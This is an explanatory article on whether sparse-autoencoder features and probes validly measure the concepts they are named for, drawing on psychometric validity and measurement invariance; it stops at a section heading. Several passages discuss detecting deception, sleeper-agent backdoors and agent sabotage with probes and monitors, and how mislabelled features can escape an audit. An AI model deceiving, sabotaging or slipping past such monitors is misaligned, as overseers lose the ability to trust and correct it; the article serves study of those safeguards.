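# Testing whether interpretable features are valid measurements of the concepts they are named for

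## What sparse-autoencoder features and probes are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, involves finding patterns in a model's internal numbers that seem to correspond to a concept, and giving each pattern a name such as "deception", "past tense" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then treat a pattern's strength on a piece of text as a measurement of the concept, much as psychologists treat a questionnaire score as a measurement of anxiety. The tests psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures the trait it is named for also apply to these patterns. The main question is whether a name always refers to the same concept, including when researchers retrain or enlarge the tool that found the pattern, switch to another method, or move to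 a new context, language or version of the model.

Most of the named patterns come from two tools, sparse autoencoders and probes, which both take a model's activations as input. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring directions in those activations, with no concept specified in advance. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to detect a concept they have already chosen.

### Activations, neurons and directions

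A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result for layer ℓ as

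h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has made its contribution. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, or h for short, is the vector at one layer for one token. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the word "bank" has one activation in a sentence about loans and a different one in a sentence about rivers.

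An obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the hypothesis that a model encodes far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, known as superposition. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If each concept has its own direction, many of these directions lie partly along any one neuron's axis, so the neuron responds to all of those concepts.

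Researchers therefore search for directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ, and that the projection of the activation vector h onto it, φ·h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results), approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful approximations. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for every concept. They also cite several studies of concepts that do not lie along a single line. A tool that assigns one direction to each name may fit such concepts badly.

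There is nonetheless good evidence that directions are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. For 82% of the directions they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the direction's strength. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write an explanation of each of 100 random directions and 100 random neurons and predict its activity on new text. They found the directions significantly more interpretable on average, though the reliability of this comparison depends on the quality of the model's explanations.

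### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to rebuild activations out of a few parts. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of F non-negative strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Each of the SAE's F units is called a latent, and has one fixed direction and a separate strength for each token. Many papers call the latents themselves "features", but here a latent becomes a feature only once somebody treats it as standing for a concept.

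Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, with weight α. Researchers care about L0, the number of latents with nonzero strength on a token, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. The original SAEs therefore penalise L1, the sum of the strengths. This also causes shrinkage, in which strengths come out too low even when the direction is clearly present. The loss does not depend on what the latents mean. Training favours whatever directions reconstruct activations accurately with little latent activity, and a language model usually labels each latent afterwards by examining the texts on which it is strongest.

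The nonlinearity σ decides which latents stay on, and the main SAE variants differ mostly in this choice:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps every positive value, however small.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so that L0 cannot exceed k.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training usually learns for each latent separately.

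The differences matter for measurement because they determine when a latent counts as present. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that ReLU lets through small positive values, which lead to false positives, and that JumpReLU's threshold removes these values.

Researchers also choose the dictionary size F, which varies widely. Gerasimov and colleagues worked mainly with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, at layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten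 million tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect choice of L0 leads to incorrect features. If so, a badly chosen setting can make a feature's name refer to the wrong thing.

### Probes and difference-in-means directions

With a probe, the concept comes first. Researchers collect examples with and without it, record the activations, and fit a classifier. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept has the form

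p = s(w·h + b),

where w is a direction, b is a constant, and s is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks w and b so that p is close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones.

A difference-in-means direction is simpler still and needs no fitting:

v = (mean of h where the concept is present) − (mean of h where it is absent)

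Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of this to find directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all emotions. Some of the resulting directions also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers reduced this by finding the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral transcripts and removing these from the emotion vectors.

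A probe is named for its training examples, but any other difference between the two groups can also affect w, even when the probe is highly accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its direction was the difference between activations on a "yes" and on a "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was over 99%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe's success at detecting triggered prompts therefore gives little reason to think that its direction represents danger in particular.

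### Steering and ablation

Researchers can also change an activation while the model runs and watch what happens to the output. Steering means changing a feature's strength, either by adding a multiple of its direction, h̃ = h + αv (α here being the size of the push), or by "clamping" a latent to a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent they had named for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Ablation means setting the strength to zero. For a latent, this amounts to subtracting its contribution from the activation. For a probe direction, the usual method is to project it out:

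h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

### A small example

Suppose that activations have three numbers instead of thousands. The average activation is (1.5, 3, 4) on past-tense verbs and (−0.5, 3, 4) on other verbs, so the difference in means is (2, 0, 0). A researcher uses this difference as the weights of a "past tense" probe and sets b = −1, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. For a verb with activation h = (1, 3, 4), the probe's score is 2×1 − 1 = 1. The logistic function turns this score into p = 0.73, the probe's estimate of the probability that the verb is in the past tense.

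Suppose a ReLU SAE with two latents, A and B, encodes the activation h = (1, 3, 4). (A real SAE would have many more latents than the activation has numbers.) Latent A has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an encoder constant of −2. Latent B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a constant of 0. The encoder weights equal the directions, and b_dec is zero. For A, the encoder computes 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. For B, it computes 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. So z = (0, 5), L0 is 1, and the reconstruction is ĥ = 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 3, 4). The squared error is 1. With an L1 penalty and α = 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.1×5 = 1.5.

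If latent A is also labelled "past tense", it and the probe give different results for the same verb, even though they use the same direction. The probe's output passes 0.5 once the first number of h exceeds 0.5, while latent A stays at zero until that number exceeds 2. Here the number is 1, so only the probe detects the past tense, and the part of h that A misses ends up in the reconstruction error. Projecting out the probe direction changes h to (0, 3, 4), but ablating latent A changes nothing because its strength is already zero. The past-tense information then stays in the model as long as the researcher leaves the reconstruction error in place. To steer towards the past tense, the researcher could add three units of A's direction to h and get (4, 3, 4).

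### Two readings of a label

In the "past tense" example, we assumed that the label's meaning was clear, but a label such as "deception" can be read in two ways. On the text reading, strong activation of the feature means that deception is present in the text, either because someone in the passage is lying or because the passage is about lying. On the model reading, it means that the model represents deception in working out what comes next, whether or not the text expresses it.

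Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who feels great, has just taken some Tylenol, no longer has any pain and would like help getting more. Two versions of the message differed only in the dose, which was 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was stronger for the higher dose, and the difference peaked just before the model's reply. The user is cheerful and nobody in the message is terrified, though a reader who knows the safe dose could tell from the text that the user is in danger. The "terrified" score is therefore wrong as a measurement of the emotion in the text, but it looks right as a measurement of what the model has worked out about the situation, which is how the researchers interpret it.

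On the text reading, a "deception" feature should be strong when a model processes a thriller in which a swindler lies to a widow, but this is no evidence that the model is deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for lying and power-seeking, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. So even the model reading doesn't establish whether the deception is the model's own, which is what a safety auditor would most like to know. Emotion directions present a similar difficulty. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they follow whichever emotion matters at the current token and do not persistently track the state of any one character, including the AI assistant. The model had separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and it used the same pair whoever was speaking.

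The choice of reading also determines what counts as a correct answer in a test. People can mark passages to test the text reading, but testing claims about the model's own deception requires establishing what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples this requires. A model that plays a deceptive character on request may have no intention of misleading anyone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to establish belief by asking the model exam questions, recording its answers, and then pressuring it to change them. On the larger models tested, one probe distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones almost perfectly, though the model's own report did about as well. Smith and colleagues had already raised a problem with designs of this kind, which is that a prompt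 can change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be sincere.

### Why the name matters in practice

People who audit or monitor AI systems cannot inspect millions of directions one at a time, so they choose among them by name. Some probes perform well. In *Telling FIBS*, with thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps the agent took after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. For the agent Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one probe led by 25 to 28 percentage points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, also covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, and has a section on the "dual role" of features named "transgressive action".

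Labels can affect which features an audit considers before any person looks at them. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. One of its tools gives an AI auditing agent a list of SAE latents from Llama 3.3 70B and their written explanations. The tool runs the model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token, then a second language model discards those marked as low-level or syntactic. If an explanation wrongly described a latent as a punctuation detector, this filter could remove it regardless of what it tracked. A latent wrongly described as "concealing information" could also reach the agent as evidence.

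## What validity and measurement invariance require of a feature

Checking a feature's label is hard because a name such as "deception" refers to something nobody can observe directly, which leaves researchers with no true value to compare with the feature's strength. Psychologists have the same difficulty measuring anxiety and intelligence. Since the 1950s they have debated what evidence justifies a score's name and when scores from different groups of people are comparable.

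### Constructs and their networks

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Developers already knew two ways to gather evidence that a test was valid. They could correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome accepted as the thing of interest, such as success in a job, or they could sample its questions from a defined body of content, as a spelling test samples words. Neither method works for a trait like anxiety, which has no agreed criterion and no complete list of contents. The committee introduced the term construct validity for such cases, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea in full. The paper defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in test performance.

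In one of their invented examples, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failure too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which favors anxiety. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition because a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

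Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws in which a construct occurs. A law can connect two constructs, a construct and something observable, or two observable things. Some of the laws must involve observables, or no result could count against the theory. For a latent labelled "deception", one law might be that the latent activates more strongly on passages in which someone lies. Another might be that lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. Together they imply that the latent will activate less strongly if a researcher edits a passage so that the speaker believes the false statement.

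Suppose a latent labeled "lying" doesn't weaken, as predicted, when a false statement is an honest mistake. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, and perhaps this latent tracks false statements of any kind. The theory may be wrong, for instance because the language model doesn't represent lies and honest mistakes separately. Or the experiment may be faulty, perhaps because the passages never make the speaker's belief clear. A researcher who relabels the latent "false statement" is making a new claim, and Cronbach and Meehl required new data to test any such reinterpretation, because it was chosen to fit the old data.

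The standard used to check a test may itself be wrong. People first judged heat by touch, and early thermometers seemed credible because they roughly agreed with it. Thermometers then proved more consistent and replaced touch as the standard. Similarly, teachers' judgements were once the standard for intelligence tests. But by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers were unimpressed, a psychologist would look for what was distorting the teachers' view. Features are usually first checked against labels from people or another language model, and when a feature and its labels disagree, the labels may be wrong.

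Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate, at least roughly, how far a test reflects its construct. In another of their examples, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity as the researchers define it. The square of this correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, which suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The share due to creativity then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

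### Agreement and separation

Two tests may correlate because of a trait both measure or a method both use. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They cited a study in which schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the ratings had in common evidently came from the rating procedure, or from a general impression of each child.

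Campbell and Fiske asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits. A test can fail the second requirement even when its parts agree. In data R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three subtests of social intelligence correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.40, even when the tasks differed in kind. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate trait.

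Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait made by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements made by methods that are as different as possible. Comparing two SAEs that differ only in their random seed mostly tests reliability. Comparing a latent with a probe trained on labelled examples comes closer to testing validity, though both read the same activations and could share the same errors. Researchers can include latents and probes as methods in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

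### Judgement, causation and realism

By the 1990s many psychologists had come to treat all of this as one kind of evidence. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. On this view validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, because the same scores may justify one interpretation and not another. Messick counted any summary of observed regularities as a score, including summaries that describe objects and institutions, so the definition covers features. Under this definition, the evidence for a "deception" feature may be strong enough to justify using it to pick out texts to read but too weak to justify accusing a model of lying.

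Messick described two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow, as when a "past tense" latent fires only on verbs that end in "-ed". In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the score, as when a "deception" latent also responds to legal vocabulary. Irrelevant influences can push scores in either direction. A maths test with difficult wording gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading test with a famous passage gives people who already know it scores that are too high. Similarly, a feature might fail to activate on a concept in a language the model handles badly, or activate too readily when the text contains the concept's name.

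Jacobs and Wallach brought measurement theory to computational systems in 2021. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites them on why accurate measurement matters for the fairness and governance of AI systems, and applies construct validity to benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Earlier studies had used factor models, which explain correlations among many scores by a few hidden variables, to look for the abilities behind benchmark scores. Kearns argues that the "abilities" they found were often stand-ins for model size. Similarly, if the length or formality of a text affects several features, they may agree closely for reasons unrelated to the concept in their labels.

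Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this tradition. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They criticised validity theory for concentrating on the meaning of terms and on correlations between attributes, and wanted research to study how an attribute affects a score. Suppose that a latent for courtroom language correlates strongly with deception in a collection of trial transcripts. If researchers take the lies out of the transcripts and the latent's activation stays the same, the latent is not a valid measure of deception by this definition, despite the correlation.

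This position is realist because it assumes that the attribute exists. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that no psychological test can be valid in this sense unless some version of scientific realism is true. The opposite position, operationalism, defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. An operationalist could define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate. Cronbach and Meehl objected that a theorist interested in the body's need for food would not accept this definition, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has used. Under strict operationalism, "deception" would name whatever a particular latent responds to. The label could then never be wrong, but an auditor would learn nothing about lying from it.

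The causal definition is easier to apply to language models than to people, because researchers can run the same model on two versions of a text that differ in one respect, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the dose of Tylenol. The condition that the attribute exists is harder to apply, and depends on how a researcher interprets the label. Some verbs in a text are clearly in the past tense, but whether a model has one internal state that deserves the name "deception" is an open question. If it has none, no feature measures it. Borsboom and colleagues explain more clearly what researchers claim when they label a feature, but testing that claim still requires Cronbach and Meehl's methods, because researchers cannot directly observe the causes.

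### Measurement invariance

Even a valid feature may work differently in different conditions. Psychologists meet this problem whenever they compare populations, and Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, for example, investigated whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. The general definition of a comparable measure is in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh. For a feature it becomes

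P(A | C, G) = P(A | C),

where A is the feature's activation on a text (its strength), C is the amount of the concept, and G is the condition, such as the language, the type of document or the version of the model. Once C is fixed, knowing G should tell us nothing more about A. The feature may still be more active in one language overall if the concept is more common there. C must also keep the same meaning throughout, so a researcher cannot use the text reading of "deception" for one language and the model reading for another.

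Invariance is relative to the conditions a study compares. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women and still fail when researchers also divide each sex by age. A feature could likewise pass a comparison of English with Serbian but fail when researchers separate the Serbian texts by alphabet, Cyrillic or Latin.

The usual way to test for invariance starts with a linear model,

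a = τ_g + λ_g c + ε.

Here a is the feature's strength and c is the amount of the concept. The intercept τ_g is the average strength in condition g when the concept is absent, the loading λ_g is the increase in strength for each extra unit of the concept, and ε is noise that averages zero. Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement and permits further comparisons:

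- Configural invariance requires the same set of features to reflect the concept in every condition, though τ and λ may differ. Researchers can then treat the features as bearing on a common concept, but cannot compare their strengths.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare differences, such as how much the strength rises between truthful and deceptive texts in each language.
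- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Equal average amounts of the concept now give equal average strengths, so researchers can compare averages between conditions. Meredith calls this strong factorial invariance.
- Strict invariance adds equal noise variance. Researchers can then also compare how widely the strengths vary, and, if the noise has the same shape in each condition, how often they cross a threshold.

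Suppose that λ is 2 in both languages, while τ is 1 in English and 0 in Serbian. Texts with c = 3 then have an average strength of 7 in English and 6 in Serbian. Metric invariance holds, because one more unit of the concept adds 2 in either language. But a researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the Serbian texts contain half a unit less of the concept.

The last level matters for monitoring. Suppose the average strength at c = 3 is 7 in both languages, and a monitor flags any text above 8. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1 in Serbian, the monitor will flag about 2% of the English texts and 16% of the Serbian ones, though they contain the same amount of the concept. Meredith makes a similar point that if a test for selecting employees or students is noisier for one group, equally qualified people have different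 chances of being chosen. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing a construct between groups, although comparing averages alone requires less. Meredith's general definition is more demanding still, because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, including its shape.

### Differential item functioning

Psychologists call a failure of invariance in a single test question differential item functioning (DIF). *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of detection methods, defines it as a difference between groups in the responses of people who have the same level of the construct. A question that one group answers correctly less often may have no DIF, because the groups may truly differ in ability, which researchers call "impact". DIF does not prove that a question is unfair, but Wallin and Huang treat it as a reason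 to inspect the question's content.

DIF is uniform if the gap between the groups, measured in log odds, is the same at every level of the construct. Otherwise it is non-uniform. Meredith argues that item bias probably comes from hidden variables that are irrelevant to the test's purpose. A latent that responds to two unrelated concepts would be an example. If the second concept is more common in one language, the latent will fire more often in that language, even when comparing texts that contain equal amounts of the first concept.

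Analysts cannot separate DIF from impact using the responses alone, so they usually rely on anchors, questions they assume to be invariant and use to put both groups on one scale. Wallin and Huang give an example in which a second group, compared with a reference group, has true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in its log odds on five questions. Only the last two questions have DIF. An analyst who uses the fifth as the anchor sets its shift to zero, which changes the other shifts to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2 and raises the second group's estimated average ability by 0.8. The first three questions now appear to have DIF and the fifth appears to have none, yet this model fits the responses exactly as well as the true one.

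One remedy is to choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the shifts, which sets their median to zero. This gives the right answer here because most of the questions are invariant. But suppose the five questions are five features for one concept, and the model is worse at Serbian than at English. Most of the features might then weaken together in Serbian. Under the same rule, the weakened features would count as normal and the one sound feature would appear biased.

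### Firing rates in two languages

An invented example shows what this means for a single feature (researchers have run a real experiment on Serbian text, with different materials). A feature fires on 90% of English texts that contain the concept and on 65% of Serbian ones. On texts without the concept it fires 5% of the time in both languages. If p is the prevalence of the concept, h the firing rate on texts with it and f the firing rate on texts without it, the overall firing rate is

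r = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose that 20% of the texts in each language contain the concept. The feature fires on 90% of those texts in English and 65% in Serbian, and on 5% of the texts without the concept in either language. Overall, it fires on 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of the English texts and 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 17% of the Serbian texts, so the concept looks more common in English even though it is equally common in both. For the feature to fire on 22% of the Serbian texts, about 28% of them would have to contain the concept.

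In the linear model, where c is 1 if a text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, the probability of firing is 0.05 + 0.85c in English and 0.05 + 0.60c in Serbian. The intercepts are equal but the loadings differ, so the feature fails metric invariance. The differential item functioning (DIF) is non-uniform because the gap appears only on texts that contain the concept.

Somebody who saw only the overall rates could not know any of this. A Serbian rate of 17% would also result from a perfectly invariant feature, with the English rates of 90% and 5%, if about 14% of the Serbian texts contained the concept. If h and f are known separately for each language, the correction is simple:

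p = (r − f) / (h − f).

Estimating h and f, however, requires texts for which researchers already know whether the concept is present.

Even when a feature is invariant, how strongly its firing indicates the concept depends on how common the concept is. If a feature fires on 90% of texts that contain the concept and 5% of texts that don't, and 20% of all texts contain the concept, then about 82% of the texts on which it fires will contain the concept. At a prevalence of 5%, the figure falls to about 49%. The firing rates are the same in both cases, but an auditor who reads the flagged texts will find a much higher proportion of false alarms in the second.

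### What does not carry over to features

A questionnaire has many questions for each trait, whereas a single feature corresponds to one question. A factor model cannot be fitted to it alone, and simple counting shows why. If the units of c are chosen so that its variance is 1, the variance of the feature's strength is λ² + θ, where θ is the variance of the noise. The data provide one number, and there are two unknowns. With three features for the same concept there are also three covariances, and if the noise in each feature is independent, the loadings follow from them:

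λ₁² = cov(a₁, a₂) · cov(a₁, a₃) / cov(a₂, a₃).

A researcher could therefore treat several latents and probes for one concept like questions on a short test. But the assumption that their noise is independent is doubtful, because they all read the same activations. In a TopK SAE, the latents also compete because only a fixed number can be active at once. Each latent's activation is zero on most tokens, so a linear model with constant noise variance fits it poorly. It may be better to model whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Using several features also doesn't remove the need for an anchor.

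The other solution is to take C from outside the model, by having people or another language model label which texts contain the concept. One feature can then be tested on its own, but the labels must be invariant too. Suppose that in both languages the feature fires on 90% of texts that contain the concept and 5% of those that don't, and that 200 of 1,000 Serbian texts contain it. The labeller finds all 200 but wrongly marks another 80. The feature fires on 180 of the 200 and 4 of the 80, so it fires on 184 of the 280 marked texts, or 66%. It fires on 36 of the other 720, or 5%. These rates are almost the same as those of the biased feature in the earlier example, but here the errors are entirely in the labels.

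Matched texts partly solve this problem. If researchers translate the same passages into both languages, each version should contain the same amount of the concept, so a difference in the feature's firing is easier to interpret. This depends on the translator preserving the concept, which is easier to ensure for past tense than for sarcasm.

### The mechanistic-validity framework

The mechanistic-validity project has turned ideas of this kind into a checklist for interpretability research. In *Case Study*, a web page on SAE features, it applies 27 criteria from five fields, which include measurement theory, the philosophy of science and pharmacology. Several of the criteria correspond directly to the psychologists' requirements:

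| Requirement | Question for SAE features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does another training run find the same features? | Weak |
| Convergent validity | Does a different method find the same features? | Weak |
| Discriminant validity | Does a "deception" feature stay inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals? | Not tested |
| Measurement invariance | Do features keep their properties with other training data or in other layers? | Not tested |
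| Construct coverage | How does a feature behave below its highest strengths? | Weak |

SAE features as a class clearly pass only one criterion, which is that it is specified what kind of thing they are supposed to be (representations). Their overall grade is between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", the two lowest grades, with the best individual features near the higher one. According to the page, many features may still be real, but the evidence is lacking.

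These grades are one project's judgement, and some are open to dispute. The page gives no figures for the overlap between training runs. According to the page, steering makes output incoherent from about ten times a feature's typical strength. This is hard to reconcile with the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, in which the model still gave intelligible answers at ten times the feature's highest observed strength. The page also states that no comparisons across methods exist, but it cites no literature search and names only SAE papers from 2023 and 2024, so readers should check that claim against current work.

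Two of the criteria also differ from the ideas they are named after. The invariance question is about retraining the SAE or moving it to another layer, while Meredith's definition is about equal scores for equal amounts of the concept. According to the page, low agreement between training runs also limits how valid any feature can be. But a trained latent gives exactly the same strength each time it processes the same activation. Retraining the SAE is more like writing a new questionnaire than giving the old one twice. If the new questionnaire has different questions, that casts doubt on the procedure for writing them, but one of the original questions may still be a good measure.

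Naming a feature "deception" implies the realist claim that the model has a concept of deception, while the usual evidence supports only the operationalist claim that a direction is active on texts that people call deceptive. Even that evidence is circular if a researcher names a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly and then uses the same texts to confirm the name.

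## How features are labelled and what labelling scores show

Researchers usually use language models both to write and to check the labels of SAE latents. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop because it involves people so little. The resulting scores are often high, and several groups have studied how much a high score proves.

### From top examples to a score

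Researchers first run the model under study over a large body of text and collect, for each latent, the passages on which it is strongest. They give these passages to another language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A scorer, which may be the same model as the explainer, then reads the description and tries to predict where the latent is active in other passages. There are three common ways to turn its predictions into a score:

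- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. If the actual strengths are 0, 0, 8 and 4 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 4 and 2, the score is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores overall scale.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent.
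- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2024, take much less compute than simulation. Researchers report the results as accuracy or AUROC, and guessing on a balanced test gives 0.5 on either scale. Fuzzing tests more strictly whether a label identifies where in a text the feature activates. Kim and colleagues think a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the general context but misses the particular tokens.

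Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They sampled 200 latents from each SAE and showed GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the passages that activated each one most strongly. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini then classified 100 passages per latent, 50 that activated it at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. For an SAE trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy was 0.90.

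### What the examples leave out

Scoring a label on new passages is still circular if those passages are also among the ones that activate the latent most strongly. Suppose a latent responds most strongly to lies told under oath and more weakly to court proceedings of any kind. The explainer is given only the strongest passages and labels the latent "lying under oath". New passages of the same strength will confirm this label, however many are used. Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling from the whole range of strengths. Korznikov and colleagues did this for scoring, and Kim and colleagues did it for one of their three explainers, which received five passages from each quarter of the range.

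Sampling weaker activations does not reveal misses, where the concept is present but the latent does not activate, because every sampled passage activates the latent. A miss may occur because a more specific latent activates instead (absorption), or because the passage is in another language.

Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the passages activating a latent that contain the concept in its label. Recall is the share of the passages containing the concept that activate the latent. If TP counts the passages with both, FP those where the latent is active without the concept, and FN the misses, then

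precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 passages contain a lie, and that a latent labelled "lying" is active on 1,500 passages, of which 1,200 contain a lie. Its precision is 1,200/1,500 = 0.80, its recall is 1,200/2,000 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.69. An explainer given the top 15 passages receives 1% of the passages on which the latent is active, and all 15 may well contain lies.

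Now suppose researchers score this label by detection, with 50 active and 50 silent passages, and the scorer recognises every lie. On average, 40 of the active passages contain a lie, so the scorer classifies those correctly and gets the other 10 wrong. Only 800 of the 98,500 silent passages contain a lie, so it misclassifies fewer than one of the 50 on average. The accuracy is about 0.90. If the latent were active on only 250 passages, 200 of them with lies, its recall would be 0.10 instead of 0.60, but the accuracy would still be 0.89. For a rare concept, a detection score with random negatives therefore gives almost no information about recall. Random negatives also make precision look better than it is if they rarely include near misses, such as honest mistakes and fiction.

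### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

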